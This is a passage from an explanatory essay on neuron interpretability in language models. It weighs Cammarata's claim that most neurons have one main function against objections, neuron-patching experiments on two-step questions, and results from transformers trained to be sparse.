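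This is the right kind of evidence, because flames and pool tables have the proposed property but are neither cats nor cars. The description still needs to be more precise. A Dobermann can look fairly pointed too, and it isn't obvious how a V shape explains the cats' legs in the original feature visualisations. The responses also don't show whether later layers use the unit the same way for cats and cars.

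If Cammarata is right, the unit has one meaning, as a detector for a kind of contour. It contributes to recognising cats much as a snow unit contributes to recognising ski resorts. His reading would mean that the unit isn't arbitrary, but also that it is no longer a candidate for a cat unit.

#### One main job

Cammarata's general explanation is what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron that responds to one pattern picks up related patterns during training, and then patterns related to those. One of his examples is a language-model neuron that responds to "iy", then to "diy", then to "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think them unrelated. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes passages from the essay in which Cammarata blames the apparent polysemanticity of early networks on "several ordinary, mostly fixable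 issues" and not on superposition.

He supports this with a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba. Neurons in such models can take strongly positive or strongly negative values, and he counts each side as a separate "pole". He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. Around 7 per cent have two related functions, and between 2 and 4 per cent remain unexplained. He also re-examined GPT-2 XL, in which his 2023 project at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7 per cent of the neurons. Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning for about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500.

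The 1.7 and 90 per cent figures come from different models, and the 2023 tools were much weaker, so, as thezvi points out, nobody has measured a like-for-like rise. Much also depends on how a single-meaning neuron is defined. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay's definition is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. IBTimes UK quotes him as calling it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

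The number of concepts counted in a neuron depends on how broadly a concept is defined. *NeuronScope* assigned six concepts to one Llama neuron, all related to programming, but under Cammarata's standard the same neuron would presumably have one main job. An average of five concepts per neuron and a figure of 90 per cent for neurons with a single job could therefore describe quite similar neurons.

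Some neurons are harder to explain as having a single meaning. *DUNE* (2026), which predates the essay, presents a method for splitting neurons into more specific parts and illustrates it on Gemma 3 270M, a very small Google model. One neuron there responds to web styling code and to conversational prose. Another responds to mathematical notation and to everyday prose, yet a single description of it scored 0.93 on an automatic test, so a good score for one description doesn't establish that a neuron has one meaning. But this evidence consists of three illustrations from a small model, and Cammarata's claim is mainly about large ones.

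Shilov and colleagues cite a follow-up by Tigges, Cammarata and others at Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), as further evidence of sparse computation by neurons, in a newer Qwen model. They report that the follow-up's short descriptions of neurons predict the neurons' strong activations. Neurons have always appeared most interpretable when strongly activated, as the butterfly units in AlexNet did.

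Nanda's second worry would remain even if every neuron had one clear meaning. A neuron that responds to pointed objects might mean something quite different in combination with another neuron, so a list of what each neuron means on its own can leave out what the model is doing. For the two-unit code for cat, dog, car and bus, for example, such a list would not include "cat".

### How much of a group does the work?

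In an experiment in the essay, Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain. When Cammarata removed 18 neurons that he had traced as a "Lion King" group, the model answered "Simba", the hero, and the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked what such a demonstration establishes. He used smaller models and his own groups of 12 neurons, so his results don't bear directly on Cammarata's 18. His questions had two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To get the right answer, "Scar", a model has to go through the intermediate answer, "Simba". Yavuz took the activations of 12 selected neurons from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?")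 and copied them into a run on the full question. He repeated this for all 4,096 subsets of the 12.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Model now prefers the halfway answer, all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Same, 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fewest neurons that switch "Scar" to "Simba" | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Questions with two separate subsets that each switch the answer | 3 | 7 | 7 |

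So the groups had effects, but switching the model's answer rarely required changing all 12 neurons. On some questions, changing a single neuron was enough. On many others, changing either of two subsets with no neuron in common was enough, mostly when the model's confidence in its original answer was low. A statement such as "these 18 neurons carry the Lion King" would be too strong on this evidence, since changing another set might have had the same effect.

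The groups were fairly specific to their question. They had much less effect on other questions, even with activations copied from the appropriate first step. But copying in activations from an unrelated two-step question also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect is disruption unrelated to Simba.

Yavuz's other experiment is more worrying for work that removes neurons by setting them to zero. In Qwen3-0.6B, he found that setting 12 neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right capital city by 27 per cent. Zeroing random neurons made no difference, and the effect of the 12 carried over to new questions. Yet when he replaced their activations with those from questions about other capitals, almost nothing changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so they could hardly have carried information about a particular capital such as Paris,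 and setting them to zero had removed a constant that the model depended on.

Shilov and colleagues also set neurons to zero, which may make some of their communities seem more necessary than they are. This is unlikely for the "an" group, because removing a signal that was constant across all text would not have an effect almost exclusively after one word. For the less specific groups, it would help to run a test that replaces the activations with ones from other prompts. Arora and colleagues largely avoided the problem by using average activations in their main agreement tests.

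### Models built to be sparse

Researchers can train a model that has to use small groups of neurons, instead of looking for such groups in an ordinary model. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues forced most of the weights to zero, so that each neuron had few connections, and obtained compact circuits that people could inspect. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina limited the activations instead. Their model has five layers, each with 8,192 MLP neurons, and at each token only the eight most active neurons in a layer keep their activations. They trained it on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by a language model.

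The sparse model's neurons are much easier to describe than those of an ordinary model. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, then used it to tell texts that activated the neuron from texts that didn't. It was right 86.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for neurons from an ordinary model that predicted the stories equally well. One neuron in the sparse model responds to stones, minerals and crystals, and is about the closest published example to a "cat" neuron. Most of the others respond to words or turns of phrase, such as "from then on" or statements that a character has learned a lesson.

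Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with probability 0.98. Korznikov and colleagues found that 11 neurons could reproduce 95 per cent of that probability with all other MLP neurons set to zero. Some of the 11 respond to single words in the prompt, one responds to a character's hunger, and those in the later layers raise the probability of verbs or of "eat" itself. When the team set the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat" and "ate" became much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely.

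They extracted circuits for 15 more prompts, including "The cat saw a mouse and started to", after which the model gives "chase" a probability of 81.5 per cent. Thirteen neurons reproduce nearly all of that probability. But removing those 13 from the intact model still leaves 47 per cent of the original probability, and 39 neurons must be removed to bring that below 20 per cent. So even a model built for small circuits has other ways to make this prediction. The paper doesn't report what the neurons in this circuit respond to, so we can't tell whether one of them represents "cat".

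#### The price, and what it buys

An ordinary model matched the sparse one's prediction loss with an eighth as many MLP neurons. Across 35 models of different widths, the loss roughly followed

loss = 1.70 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the width of the MLP layer relative to the vector passed between layers, and K is the number of neurons allowed to be active. By this formula, cutting K from 64 to 8 costs the same as making the layer 2.3 times narrower. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign for larger sparse models. But the widest layers also wasted neurons. With M at 64 and K at 8, nearly 23 per cent of them were almost never active. And nobody has shown that the formula holds beyond children's stories.

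The most useful evidence about ordinary models may be a control. The team trained a model with the same 8,192 neurons per layer but no limit on how many could be active, and its neurons scored only 66.7 per cent. Having many neurons was clearly not enough to give each one a single describable meaning. The clean neurons came from the limit on activity, which ordinary training doesn't impose. Bricken and colleagues trained a model with an even stricter limit, and its neurons stayed polysemantic, perhaps because there were only 512 of them.

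To see how mixed neurons might arise, Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each sparse neuron corresponded mainly to about 20 dense ones, and each dense neuron to about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined four sparse neurons that respond to "own", "they", "together" and "upon". The weights of a dense neuron also resembled a weighted average of its corresponding sparse neurons' weights (cosine similarity around 0.60, compared with 0.15 for a shuffled version).

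This is what the superposition hypothesis predicts when a layer has fewer neurons than features, and the features here were learned from text rather than chosen by an experimenter. But the dense layer was trained only to copy a layer eight times its size. A dense layer trained directly on text could represent different features, or fewer. The experiment therefore shows that compression can produce polysemantic neurons, but it does not establish that compression produced the ones in GPT-2 or Llama.

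Sparse neurons that were often active together corresponded to more of the same dense neurons than those that were rarely active together. This seems to contradict the toy models of superposition, in which features that share units should seldom occur together. The result may come from the measure, which records which dense neurons are active, on average, when a given sparse neuron is. Two sparse neurons that are usually active on the same text will be matched to many of the same dense neurons, even if the dense layer represents them with different neurons.

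Ordinary models may also be getting sparser. Arora and colleagues suggest this as a reason why neuron circuits in recent models are so small. They point to mixture-of-experts designs, which send each token through only a few of many separate MLP blocks. Korznikov and colleagues cite the same designs as proof that very wide layers are computationally feasible, but note that the active units in these designs are still polysemantic.
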